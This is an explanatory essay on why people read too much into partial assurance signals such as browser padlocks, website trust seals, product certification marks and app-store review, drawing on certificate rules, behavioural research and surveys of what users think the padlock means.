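# How people overread partial assurance signals such as padlocks and seals

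## What padlocks, seals, certification marks and app review certify

An assurance signal is a visible sign that someone has checked something about a product, site or system. Examples include the padlock in a browser's address bar, the trust seal on an online shop, the certification mark on a phone charger and the approval an app store gives before it lists an app. A signal's scope is what the checker looked at, on which object or version, against which standard, and when. The scope is usually narrow, and an icon can show very little of it. Overreading a signal means believing that it covers more than its scope.

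Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to collect passwords or card numbers, are the standard example. Nathalie (2020), in *Concerns with Let's Encrpyt repeated issuing for known fraudulent sites*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list on security policy, complained that the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt kept issuing certificates for a fraudulent site at credit-suisse.services. The certificates were valid because whoever ran the site controlled that domain name, and a browser that had not yet flagged the page as phishing would have shown a padlock beside the address. A Credit Suisse customer who typed in a password there would have sent it to the thief over an encrypted connection.

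### The padlock

The padlock means that the connection uses HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. When a browser opens an HTTPS address, the server sends a certificate, a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a domain name. The browser checks that a certificate authority it trusts signed the file and that the name in the file matches the name in the address bar. The browser and server then agree on a secret key. Mozilla's *Transport Layer Security (TLS)* explains that they use this key to encrypt all later messages, including headers and page contents. The owner of a café's wifi network cannot read that traffic or alter it without being detected.

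The protection of a secure connection ends at the server. A connection can be private and tamper-free even when the site is malicious or an intruder has taken it over. Felt, Reeder and colleagues therefore treated connection security and website trustworthiness as separate matters in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, the 2016 paper behind a redesign of Chrome's icons.

An ordinary certificate, known as a domain-validated certificate, proves only that the applicant controls a domain name. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for checking this. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, an authority can send the applicant a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records (the public entries that direct browsers to a site). Until March 2028, the authority may instead email the value to an address such as admin@ or webmaster@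 at that domain and wait for a reply that contains it.

The same rules limit how old the check may be. Since March 2026 a certificate can last at most 200 days, and an authority can rely on a domain check it made up to 200 days before issuing, so the proof of control behind a valid certificate may be about 400 days old. Both limits fall to 100 days in March 2027. In March 2029 the limits become 47 days for the certificate and 10 for the check, which lowers the maximum age to about 57 days.

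An ordinary certificate leaves out most of what a shopper wants to know. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015), who headed the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, described the certificate as an assertion that a public key belongs to a domain, with no information about the site's reputation, safety or real-world identity. Even a large bank could therefore look anonymous. *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation SSL Certificates* (Biddle, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2009) reports that, on the genuine Wells Fargo site, Firefox at the time displayed the domain wellsfargo.com as "run by (unknown)".

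Before issuing an extended validation certificate, the certificate authority checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. The certificate carries the organisation's name, business address, place of incorporation and registration number, but the encryption is no stronger. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) states that the certificate concerns only the holder's identity and gives no assurance that the holder is actively in business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. Yet the guidelines also list, as a secondary purpose, helping to establish the legitimacy of a business that claims to operate a website, which could lead readers to expect more than a confirmed name and address.

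In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock in its address bar with a neutral settings symbol. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gave as one reason that many users thought the lock meant a site was trustworthy, which it did not. The lock still appears one click deeper, next to the connection details. Firefox merged its security and privacy panels in March 2026. According to Mozilla's *How do I tell if my connection to a website is secure?*, a shield with a check mark now means that the browser has reached the address shown, the connection is encrypted, and Firefox is blocking trackers on the page. The tracker blocking is done by the browser, so it is no evidence about the site. To see who holds a site's extended validation certificate, Firefox users must open the panel and click again.

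### Trust seals

A trust seal is a badge on a website showing that a third party vouches for the site's privacy practices, security scanning or business conduct. The badges look much alike, though these are quite different things to vouch for.

Privacy seals, of which TRUSTe's was for years the best known, are based on a review, normally annual, of what a site declares about personal data and whether its practices meet the programme's rules. A site can collect a great deal of data and still pass if it discloses the collection and the rules permit it. The reviewer does not test the site's servers for weaknesses or check whether the shop delivers its goods.

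Security-scan seals, such as the one long sold under the McAfee SECURE name, come from an automated scanner that checks the site from outside, often every day, for known vulnerabilities and malicious code. They therefore reflect more recent checks than the other seals do. The scanner cannot detect flaws missing from its list, or anything the site's owner does with customers' data after receiving it.

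The main North American example of a seal for business conduct is the accreditation seal of the Better Business Bureau, a network of non-profit organisations that handle consumer complaints. An accredited business commits to standards such as truthful advertising and prompt answers to complaints, and the local bureau reviews its record. The Bureau states that accreditation does not mean it has evaluated the firm's competence or the quality of its products.

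Some seals add no check beyond the certificate. DigiCert (2019), which sells certificates, explained in a beginner's guide that visitors could see the identity details in a site's certificate by clicking either the padlock or DigiCert's seal. A shopper who treats the padlock and such a seal as independent endorsements is counting the same check twice.

### Certification marks

A certification mark on a product is a claim that it meets a stated standard. Who checked that claim varies more than the marks show.

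The CE mark, which the European Union requires on many kinds of product, often rests on the manufacturer's own declaration. Under EU law on electrical safety, the manufacturer of a mains-powered household appliance must assess the design against the legal requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the mark. No authority approves the appliance before it goes on sale, although national inspectors can later demand the file or withdraw the product. For riskier products, such as heart pacemakers, the manufacturer must use an outside assessor, known as a notified body, whose four-digit number appears beside the letters. A shopper who does not know about the number cannot tell from the mark which products had an outside assessment. With or without the number, the mark does not mean that the product was made in Europe, is durable or works well.

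The UL mark, common on electrical goods in North America, always involves an outside laboratory. UL Solutions, which owns the mark, tests samples against a named safety standard, mainly for hazards such as fire and electric shock, then sends inspectors to the factory to check whether production still matches the tested samples. This is stronger evidence than a maker's own declaration, but it covers only samples of one model and the hazards in one standard. UL also has a separate mark for components. A power supply with that mark has met the requirements for a part to be built into something larger, but the finished machine may never have been tested in a laboratory.

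### App review

App review means the checks an app store makes before it lists an app or an update. Apple says its reviewers examine every app and update submitted to the App Store, and that it also scans each one for malware. Its guidelines group the requirements under safety, performance, business, design and law. They cover, for example, whether the app crashes, whether the description matches what it does, whether it sells digital goods through Apple's payment system, and whether it contains objectionable material. Some of these requirements protect the user and others protect Apple's business or the look of the store, and a listing does not show which ones the reviewer spent time on.

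Google describes a similar combination of automated and human review to check apps against its Play store policies. Its Play Protect service continues to scan apps after people install them.

Both stores also display a summary of the data each app collects, which the developer fills in. Users are most likely to read too much into approval here, because the store has not established that the summary is accurate. Google tells developers that they alone are responsible for its accuracy, since only they know everything their app does with data. App review is also not an audit of the developer's servers, where most of the user's information ends up, and content that the app fetches from those servers can change the day after approval without a new submission.

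### Forms of overreading

People can stretch a scope in three directions, and it helps to keep them apart because a different sentence would correct each one.

A reader may attach the signal to the wrong property. The classic mistake is to take encryption as a sign of honesty, and another is to take a CE mark as a sign of quality. Official sources can make this kind of mistake too. In a 2019 public warning, *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns*, the FBI told people not to trust a site merely because it had a lock icon, and acknowledged that security training had long encouraged them to look for one. But the same notice described website certificates as third-party verification "that a site is secure", repeating the misreading it was meant to correct.

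A reader can also understand what a signal certifies but mistake what it applies to. The certificate at credit-suisse.services correctly identified that domain, but the visitor took it to identify Credit Suisse. *Don't Rely on the Padlock*, from the consumer advice column Ask Leo!, explains that HTTPS confirms a site is the one it claims to be, which may not be the one you think it is. Its example is an address that begins with www.ebay.com and continues into somebody else's domain. Mozilla's *Secure website certificate* overlooks this distinction when it describes control of the domain name as ensuring that users reach the legitimate site and not a spoofed copy. That holds if the user has the right address to begin with. Reading a UL component mark as covering the whole machine is the same mistake.

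The remaining error is to rely on a check that covered this property of this object, but at an earlier time or in an earlier state. From its launch until January 2019, Let's Encrypt looked up each domain in Google Safe Browsing, a list of known dangerous sites, before it issued a certificate. Netcraft, an internet security company, pointed out that with automated issuance the certificate was likely to be in place before the phisher had uploaded any phishing content. A clean result could therefore be accurate when the certificate was issued but of very little use a day later. People can make the same error with an app whose server-side content changes after review, or with a yearly privacy seal that is eleven months old.

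The bank customer in the opening case probably made two errors at once, believing that the site belonged to her bank and that the padlock meant it was safe.

### Overreading and false signals

In all three forms the signal itself is true. A signal can also be false because the issuer skipped the check or did it badly, and then even a reader who knows exactly what it covers is misled. In 2016, Felt and colleagues found that one mobile browser, UC Browser for iOS, showed a green shield whether or not the connection was encrypted. Lax certificate authorities have caused the same problem, and Biddle and colleagues thought they were part of the reason for introducing extended validation. False signals call for supervision of the issuer, since better wording would not fix them.

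Whether users overread a signal or its issuer was lax depends on what the issuer undertook to check, which people dispute. Nathalie called Let's Encrypt's conduct malpractice. Jonathan Rudenberg replied that the Baseline Requirements require an authority to have documented procedures for high-risk requests, that Let's Encrypt's public code showed it had them, and that no rule required it to refuse this site. He added that Google Safe Browsing was already blocking the domain, which he considered the right place to stop phishing. Matthew Hardeman wrote that a certificate is only meant to guarantee that a visitor to siterunbymonster.com is really talking to siterunbymonster.com. Paul Walsh considered this attitude irresponsible and argued that any company that learns criminals are abusing its service should at least try to stop them.

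Rudenberg was right under the rules at the time, and the padlock at credit-suisse.services was accurate, though people could read too much into it. Walsh's objection is a proposal to widen what the padlock certifies, and it has some moral force. But as Aas had explained five years earlier, browsers trust many certificate authorities, and an attacker needs only one of them. If the padlock also certified something about a site's content, that assurance would be only as reliable as the checks made by the least careful authority browsers trust.

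## Why a narrow assurance may be read as a broad one

A customer who typed her password into credit-suisse.services may have been reasoning sensibly. If few thieves had used encryption, the padlock would have been decent evidence that the site was honest, even though nobody had checked its honesty. Overreading can also come from the halo effect, in which one good attribute colours people's view of the rest. People may also assume that a sign is displayed because it matters to their decision, or follow a rule of thumb that spares them the work of finding out. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person, but they have different implications for who will go wrong and what would help.

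### Inference from who carries the signal

A narrow signal is evidence of general quality as long as good actors carry it more often than bad ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let P(t) be the probability that a site is trustworthy before a shopper looks for the signal, and P(t|s) the probability once she has seen it. Then

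P(t|s) = P(s|t) P(t) / [P(s|t) P(t) + P(s|not t) P(not t)]

where P(s|t) is the share of trustworthy sites that have the signal and P(s|not t) is the share of untrustworthy sites that have it. Seeing the signal should raise her estimate only if P(s|t) is larger than P(s|not t). What the issuer checked does not appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on which sites end up with the signal.

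A lot can change while the check stays the same. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 honest sites and 100 fraudulent ones, so 9.1% of all sites are fraudulent.

| Honest sites with the signal | Fraudulent sites with the signal | Fraudulent share of sites with it | Fraudulent share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 5 (5%) | 5 of 405 (1.2%) | 95 of 695 (13.7%) |
| 980 (98%) | 90 (90%) | 90 of 1,070 (8.4%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
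| 300 (30%) | 60 (60%) | 60 of 360 (16.7%) | 40 of 740 (5.4%) |

When 40% of honest sites and only 5% of fraudulent ones have the signal, a shopper who sticks to sites that have it cuts her risk of landing on a fraudulent site from 9.1% to 1.2%, even if the issuer checked nothing she cares about.

If 98% of legitimate sites and 90% of fraudulent ones show the signal, seeing it lowers the risk only to 8.4%, so checking for it helps little. Its absence is more informative, because a third of the few sites without it are fraudulent. Signals move towards this state as they become cheap, as the padlock did once certificates were free. A browser maker would then do more good by warning about missing encryption than by marking its presence.

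If 30% of honest sites and 60% of fraudulent ones carry the signal, the shopper should avoid it, since 16.7% of the sites with it are fraudulent, compared with 5.4% of those without it. This is adverse selection, where the less trustworthy are more likely to seek and obtain a signal. In insurance, for example, bad drivers want more cover than good ones, and the insurer cannot easily tell them apart. A seal is at risk of adverse selection when the checks are light and doubtful sites have the most to gain, since famous shops already have their customers' trust. The sites also pay the certifier, so it loses a fee whenever it turns one away. In 2006, Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

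Edelman gave two reasons why such a seal might survive, even though shoppers who reasoned by Bayes' rule would discover that it was worthless and sites would then stop paying for it. First, some users learn slowly and judge the seal by the sites that had it in earlier years. TRUSTe's founding members were trustworthy companies that preferred private certification to the regulation then threatening them, and their good name helped the more dubious members who came later. If so, the average quality of certified sites should fall over time. Second, other users may never learn, and a seal can pay for itself if there are enough of them. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, so a site that made $10 from each extra customer would recover the full fee from 800 people who took the seal at face value.

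A shopper who trusts a signal because of the kinds of sites that usually carry it is not, strictly speaking, overreading it. She may know that the padlock covers only the connection, but infer that the site is probably honest because, in her experience, crooks rarely bother with encryption. If she is wrong, it is because her experience is out of date. She could lose her money even though she would pass a comprehension test on what the padlock covers.

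Reading an organic label as a sign of healthier food looks like a mistake but is partly sound. Many people believe that organic foods are healthier than their conventional counterparts, although there is no conclusive scientific evidence for this. Perkovic and Orquin (2018), in *Implicit Statistical Learning in Real-World Environments Behind Ecologically Rational Decision Making*, counted the products in six Danish supermarkets and compared the counts with nine food and nutrition experts' health ratings of 59 food categories. Organic products were more common in the healthier categories. They made up 84% of the wholewheat pasta but 8% of the white pasta and 2% of the candy. On the experts' seven-point scale, organic products averaged 4.47 and conventional ones 3.44. The label is therefore a reasonable guide for someone shopping across many categories, but it doesn't help in choosing between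 two similar products, such as two bags of crisps.

Perkovic and Orquin then asked 637 Danes to estimate how much of each category was organic and how healthy it was. The participants' estimates of the organic share tracked the true figures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65. But their estimates showed a much closer link between organic and healthy categories (0.72) than the shop counts and expert ratings did (0.35). Perkovic and Orquin thought that belief in this link might itself have influenced the estimates.

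### The halo effect

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguished a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone guess that the traits they know little about are also good. In the strong form, their liking changes how they judge even traits they can observe clearly and could have assessed independently.

To test the strong form, they showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and respectful towards students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and nearly all of the second. Another 34 students watched without sound and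 rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both interviews, so he had not simply smiled more in the warm one.

The students did not notice that their liking for the man had affected their ratings. When the experimenters asked, most denied it, some heatedly. Those who had seen the cold interview wrongly reported the reverse, that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. If seals work in the same way, researchers cannot rely on shoppers to say whether a seal swayed them.

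A seal is only one attribute, whereas Nisbett and Wilson varied the students' whole impression of the man. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to the case of a seal. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor. Even so, most overreading of padlocks and seals would be the weak form, because a shopper at the checkout cannot inspect a firm's refund record or the state of its servers and has to guess.

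The weak form is hard to tell apart from sensible inference, since good qualities sometimes do go together. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask about an attribute with no plausible connection to the check. If a padlock makes people expect a site's chocolate to taste better, they are probably not reasoning from knowledge of fraud rates. Walton College's *How Consumers Are Swayed by Products’ Nutrient Content and Processing Claims* gives a milder example from food research, in which claims about how a product was processed raised shoppers' ratings of its nutrition.

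### Conversational implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice studied how people convey more than their words mean. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of a driver beside a stranded car who says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by who replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it may be open and have petrol, because otherwise the remark would be no use to him. Grice called this implied meaning a conversational implicature. The hearer presumes that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant, and works out what the speaker must believe for the remark to fit.

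A shopper can reason in the same way at a checkout. Somebody put a badge next to the box for the card number, and there would be no point unless it bore on whether to fill in the box. The shopper wants to know whether the seller will cheat them, so they conclude that it presumably won't. This conclusion can be false even if every word on the badge is true, because a true statement can have a false implicature. Grice also observed that surplus information can mislead, because hearers assume there is a point in providing it. In consumer research, Hastak and Mazis (2011) classified truthful but misleading advertising and labelling claims in *Deception by implication*.

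Grice thought that expectations like those in conversation also govern practical cooperation. For example, someone mixing a cake does not expect her helper to hand her an oven cloth at that stage. Treating an icon as a remark is therefore less odd than it may seem, but identifying the speaker is a more serious difficulty. A shop owner chooses to display a seal, but a browser automatically shows a padlock on every encrypted page, and a user who understood this would have no reason to take it as a comment on the page in front of her. Implicature is therefore a better explanation for the overreading of seals than of padlocks, unless users imagine that the browser maker picks out the good sites.

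Readers can also misjudge why a sign is there. Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein (2019), in *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures*, considered labels the law requires. A regulator may require a company to disclose an ingredient because it is harmful, because people have a right to know what they are buying, or because an interest group pressed for it. A consumer who mistakes the motive may conclude that a harmless product is dangerous. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities*, argue that a firm can give some true information more prominence than it deserves and thereby mislead even rational people who are aware of the tactic.

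A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, as the passer-by could by saying that the garage might be shut. A security seal with the words "we scan this site for malware and do not check whether it delivers orders" should therefore mislead fewer people than the bare seal. Similarly, under the United States guidance on environmental marketing in eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, an environmental seal that does not convey its basis is likely to suggest a general environmental benefit. In its example, a product has earned an "EarthSmart" seal for low chemical emissions in use and has no other environmental merit. The bare seal would be deceptive, but one that read "EarthSmart Certified for reduced chemical emissions during product usage" would not. The Federal Trade Commission had some evidence for this approach, since a study it cited in *Guides for Use of Environmental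 Marketing Claims* indicated that qualifying words might focus consumers on specific benefits.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that readers give weight to information because they think somebody chose to provide it. In *Base Rates, Representativeness, and the Logic of Conversation* (1991), Schwarz, Strack and colleagues gave 44 German students base rates along with details about a person that had no diagnostic value. The students relied more on these details when told that a psychologist had written them than when told that a computer had drawn them at random.

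### Rules of thumb

Someone who follows the old advice to look for the lock replaces a hard question, whether this shop is honest, with an easy one, whether there is a lock. She can do this without estimating fraud rates or guessing at anyone's motives.

Trust in the issuer can have the same effect. A shopper who thinks well of Apple or the Better Business Bureau may accept whatever carries the name, without asking what the organisation checked. According to *The Consumer Product Selection Process in an Internet Age*, a paper on online shopping, consumers rely on the implicit endorsement of respected shops and magazines that merely sell or display a product. An app store is such a shop, and it does carry out some checks, which makes it more tempting to treat a listing as an endorsement.

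Such rules save effort. A researcher reported in an interview for Georgetown's McDonough School of Business that shoppers searched less, and bought more sugary products, when some ketchups were labeled as containing no high-fructose corn syrup. If saving effort were the only reason people overread such signals, they should do it less when the decision matters to them and they take their time.

### Where the predictions part

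Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time: who has the signal, which attribute they ask about, or the wording beside the signal.

| Explanation | When fraudsters adopt the signal | For attributes unrelated to the check | When the scope is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Trust fades as people learn of it | No effect, unless they go with the signal in practice | Little change |
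| Halo effect | Little change while the signal still makes a good impression | Trust rises | Little change |
| Implicature | Little direct change | Trust rises only if they matter to the decision at hand | Trust narrows |
| Rule of thumb | Trust fades slowly, as the rule fails or people learn a new one | Depends on the rule, or on what people trust the issuer for | Little change if the reader skips the text |

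Real behaviour is harder to interpret than the table suggests. If people keep trusting a signal after fraudsters start using it, the cause could be a halo effect or habit, but it could equally be inference by people who don't know about the fraud. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to give participants the fraud rates. Similarly, if stating what the signal covers doesn't change how people read it, that is only weak evidence against implicature unless the experimenter has made sure they read the statement.

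In *Consumer Inferences and Heuristics Under Incomplete Information*, Yu (2025) used product claims to test several of the explanations against one another. Participants chose between two milks of the same size and price, only one of which listed its protein content. The figure was either 96 grams per half gallon, well above the average of about 64, or 32 grams, well below it. Most people chose the milk with the figure, whether it was high or low. Attention alone cannot explain this, because in a similar choice between packs of bacon, about 60% avoided the pack that listed its saturated fat.

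One of these experiments came close to testing an assurance signal. Yu told half of 400 participants that the manufacturer had supplied the protein figure. Yu told the others that an independent non-profit laboratory picked milks at random to test, so a missing figure meant only that the laboratory had not yet picked that milk. Because nobody had chosen to advertise the protein and the mere presence of a figure was no evidence of quality, implicature and sound inference both predict that the preference for the labelled milk should disappear. Yet 70% still chose the milk with the high figure over its unlabelled rival, and 78% chose the milk with the low figure over its unlabelled rival. Yu concluded that people were applying too broadly a rule that a good attribute means a good product. A halo effect would produce much the same result.

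This is hard to reconcile with the German experiment, in which random selection did reduce people's reliance on useless details. One possible reason is that the German students could use base rates, while Yu's participants had almost nothing else to distinguish the two milks. Another experiment by Yu supports this explanation. When participants first read that an average cup of milk has around 8 grams of protein, the share who chose a milk labelled with 4 grams fell from 57% to 46%. The evidence is tentative because reading this fact did not reduce the label's overall effect by a statistically significant amount.

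The label's effect did not vary significantly with response time or with how seriously participants said they had answered, which suggests that lack of effort does not explain it. The effect was stronger among participants who cared more about protein. If the same is true of padlocks and seals, the shoppers most worried about fraud may rely on them most.

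## Surveys and interviews on what people think the signals mean

How a padlock affects a shopper who worries about fraud depends on what she thinks it covers. Surveys asking people what the padlock means have produced very different results. In one survey 7% of people explained it correctly and in another 11% did, while in a third only about 3% took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy. The differences are partly due to who took part, but probably more to how the researchers worded the question and which answers they counted as correct.

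### The 11% figure

*It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey of 1,880 people in the United States, aged 18 to 64, who had used Chrome in the past week. The participants came from a crowdworking site, earned $0.85 each and typically took about six minutes. All three researchers worked at Google, which makes Chrome and had announced in 2018 that it planned to stop marking encrypted pages as secure.

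Most of the survey was about an imaginary purchase, but at the end everyone saw the padlock and a list of things it might mean, and could choose as many as they liked. The most popular choice was "the website is secure", at 74%. About 70% chose the correct answer, "the connection to the website is secure", and 51% chose the statement that it is safe to enter data on the site.

Only 11% of respondents chose a secure connection as the padlock's sole meaning. Another 59% chose it along with at least one other meaning, and the remaining 30% did not choose it but expected some other protection, for example against phishing. The researchers called these groups well-informed, over-confident and misinformed, respectively. They combined the last two groups for their headline finding that 89% of people had misconceptions about the padlock.

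That total includes both people who knew that the padlock concerned the connection (the 59%) and people who did not. Whether the 59% also believed something false depends partly on what they meant by the other boxes they ticked. A "secure" website could mean one run by honest people, or just one that arrives over a secure connection. Browser designers have also used the word loosely. In 2016, Felt and colleagues tested words to go beside Chrome's green lock and picked "secure" as one of the two most promising. Someone who had learned what the lock meant from such a label could tick "the website is secure" in good faith.

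Listing the possible answers also prompts people to choose ones they would not have thought of themselves. Of those who said the website was secure, 30% also said it respected their privacy, and some of them may not have connected padlocks with privacy until they saw the option.

The 51% who thought it safe to enter data are harder to excuse, because people lose money to phishers by acting on this belief. That makes the 51% figure a better single measure of dangerous overreading in the survey than the 89% figure.

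### The same shop with a different icon

Before answering the question about meaning, participants looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop that sold plants. The address bar showed a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon (a pair of sliders, which Chrome adopted the following year) or no icon, and the picture imitated either a phone or a desktop computer. The researchers assigned the icon at random and matched the device to the one each person used. Results did not differ significantly between devices, so the researchers pooled them.

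Of the people who saw the padlock, 74% agreed that they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% of those who saw the sliders and 50% of those who saw no icon. People were assigned to these groups at random, so the icon itself must have caused most of this drop.

Participants also briefly explained how they had judged the shop, and one researcher marked every explanation that mentioned the padlock or its absence.

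| Icon shown | Brought up the padlock or its absence | Of these, would continue | Of the others, would continue | Of everyone, would continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% | 89% | 63% | 74% |
| Sliders | 23% | 21% | about 63% | 53% |
| None | 26% | 17% | 61% | 50% |

The "about 63%" in the second row can be calculated from the other figures in that row. People who did not mention the padlock were about equally willing to buy whichever icon they saw. Almost all of the difference in intention to buy came from the minority who did mention it. People also commented far more often on a padlock that was present than on one that was missing, as expected, because an absence is hard to notice.

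These subgroups may be misleading because people wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, and someone who has already decided to buy can cite the padlock as a respectable reason. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study got the causes of their own judgements backwards, so explanations like these may be wrong.

The drop from 74% to about 50% doesn't prove that people overread the padlock either. In 2022 a missing padlock in Chrome was a fair sign that the connection wasn't encrypted, so even someone who knew exactly what the padlock covered would have hesitated to type a card number into the page.

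Comparing people's understanding with their trust gives better evidence. Among those who had mentioned the padlock, 88% of the people who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Since most people who understood the padlock still trusted the shop, teaching everyone its meaning might not have changed many decisions.

Most participants judged the shop by its look, structure or content. One wrote that it looked professional enough to have adequate security. This is close to a halo effect, because the participant guessed at the security of the servers from the quality of the web design.

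### Words that reassured

The researchers then asked participants to suppose that the page had not told them enough about the shop's security and trustworthiness, and to click where they would normally go to learn more. Half of those shown the padlock clicked it, and 40% of those shown the sliders clicked them. Of those shown no icon, 16% clicked the empty space where one would have been. Only 6% of those shown the padlock clicked the web address, although the address is often the best clue that a site is an imitation.

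Everyone then saw the panel that Chrome opens when a user clicks the icon. Its main message was that the connection was secure. It also had lines about the site's certificate and cookies, and the phone version included a small padlock. It had no information about whether the shop would deliver the plants.

The panel made people who had complained about the missing padlock much more willing to continue with the order. The share who would continue rose from 21% to 78% among those who had seen the sliders icon, and from 17% to 78% among those who had seen no icon. Among people who had cited the padlock's presence, it rose from 89% to 94%.

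Von Zezschwitz and colleagues concluded that browsers could explain connection security better in a panel like this, which has room for words, than with an icon. They were probably right that the extra room helps, but the jump from 21% to 78% doesn't show whether participants understood the words as narrowly as they were written. Some participants may have feared that the connection was unencrypted, which the panel directly addressed. Others may have wanted to know whether the shop was honest and accepted a statement about encryption as the answer.

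What people marked as useful gives some support to the second explanation. On the desktop version, the item they most often picked as helpful for deciding on the purchase was the line about the certificate (30%), but their comments indicated that few knew what a certificate was. Most described it as something to do with security. The wording may have encouraged them to pick it, since asking which information would help most with the purchase implies that some of it would. Also, no comparison group saw a panel without any mention of security, so part of the rise could come from receiving any details at all.

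All these percentages reflect what people said they would do when shown a picture. The researchers expected that in real life people would think less about the lock and be keener to finish a purchase they had chosen to make. If so, the survey overstates how many sales a legitimate shop would lose if the padlock disappeared.

### Open questions and strict marking

An open question asked seven years earlier had made people's understanding look much better. In 2015 Felt and colleagues recruited volunteers to install a Chrome extension. If the page a volunteer loaded was encrypted, the extension offered a short survey that showed a screenshot of the address bar and asked what the green symbol beside the address meant to them.

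Of the 733 people who answered, 40.1% described the connection, usually as encrypted or secure; 34.4% named HTTPS or the encryption standard it uses; and 35.7% spoke of security in more general terms. An answer could count in more than one category. About 3% said the lock meant the site was trustworthy, which the researchers called an unfortunate but rare misconception.

These volunteers were not typical. About 90% of participants in the wider study were men, and many had heard of it through technology websites. Felt and colleagues therefore treated their results as an upper limit on how well Chrome users in general understood the browser's symbols.

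The 3% is also likely to be too low, even for this group, because the question was open. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so someone who writes only "secure connection" may also believe that the shop is honest without mentioning it. A list of tempting options is likely to give a figure that is too high.

The researchers also marked the same answers differently. In 2015, 12% of people called the site or page secure, and Felt and colleagues counted this as at least partly right. In the 2022 survey, anyone who ticked "the website is secure" was excluded from the well-informed 11%. The studies also differed in how they marked the belief that it is safe to enter data. Felt and colleagues put such answers in their most correct category, "connection", when people seemed to mean that nobody could intercept what they sent, but the 2022 survey counted the same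 belief as a misconception.

Two people independently marked each answer in the 2015 study and agreed on 91% of them. They agreed because they were applying the same rules, and another team could apply different rules just as consistently. If only a description of the connection counts as understanding, 40% of the volunteers understood the lock, but nearly all of them did if any mention of security is enough.

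The worst result comes from a UK survey of 528 web users aged 18 to 86, just over half of whom had a university degree. Carroll describes it in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* Of the 463 people who answered a question about whether they knew what the padlock in Chrome meant, 63% knew or thought they knew, and 7% gave the correct meaning. Carroll also says 5% of UK adults know the correct meaning, without explaining the difference.

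Not all of the other 93% overread the padlock. More than a third of those who answered did not claim to know what it meant, so they could not have read too much into it. At most 56% thought they knew and were wrong. Some of these wrote that the padlock showed a secure web page, an answer that Felt and colleagues would have marked more leniently. Others believed it showed that the site was genuine, or free of viruses and suspicious links, which would be wrong under any marking scheme.

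### Agreement across countries

In *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), Herbert, Becker and colleagues asked 12,351 people in 12 countries to rate true and false statements about digital security from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). One of the false statements was that HTTPS shows that a website is trustworthy. Its average rating was 4.05 in India, above 3.5 in eight other countries, and lower in Germany, Israel and the United States.

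People who are unsure tend to agree with statements, so this format probably overstates how widely the misconception is held. Averages also hide the spread of answers, so a score of 3.6 could come from a population that half agrees or from one that is sharply divided. Herbert and colleagues found middling averages on most of their topics and interpreted them as a sign more of general uncertainty than of firm false beliefs.

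They then combined responses to five statements about HTTPS into one score, where a higher score meant more misconceptions, and looked for factors that predicted it. Age, gender and education did not, but Indians scored 0.72 of a standard deviation higher than otherwise similar Germans. More surprisingly, people who looked for information about digital security scored 0.13 of a standard deviation higher than those who did not, and people with professional experience in IT scored 0.08 higher than those without it. People who had experienced cybercrime scored slightly lower.

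These last differences are small, and everything the researchers measured accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the score. Still, one would expect them if much of the available advice tells people to look for the lock, as the FBI acknowledged security training had long done. The survey cannot establish that the advice caused the confusion, because people who are already confused may be more likely to look for help.

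Set side by side, the four surveys hardly measure the same thing.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 733 mostly tech-savvy Chrome users | Explain the lock in their own words, just after loading an encrypted page | 40% described the connection and about 3% said that the site was trustworthy |
| Von Zezschwitz and colleagues | 1,880 Chrome users in the US | Choose any number of meanings from a list | 70% chose the connection, but only 11% chose nothing else |
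| Carroll | 463 web users in the UK | Say whether they knew the meaning, and what it was | 7% were correct |
| Herbert and colleagues | 12,351 people in 12 countries | Rate a false statement about HTTPS | Average agreement of 4.05 out of 5 in India, and above 3.5 in eight other countries |

The surveys support the broad claim that people in many countries commonly believe the padlock is a general guarantee of safety, and that few people outside technical circles can say what it covers. However, none of the figures in the last column can be read as the share of people who understand the padlock.

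### People who expect too little

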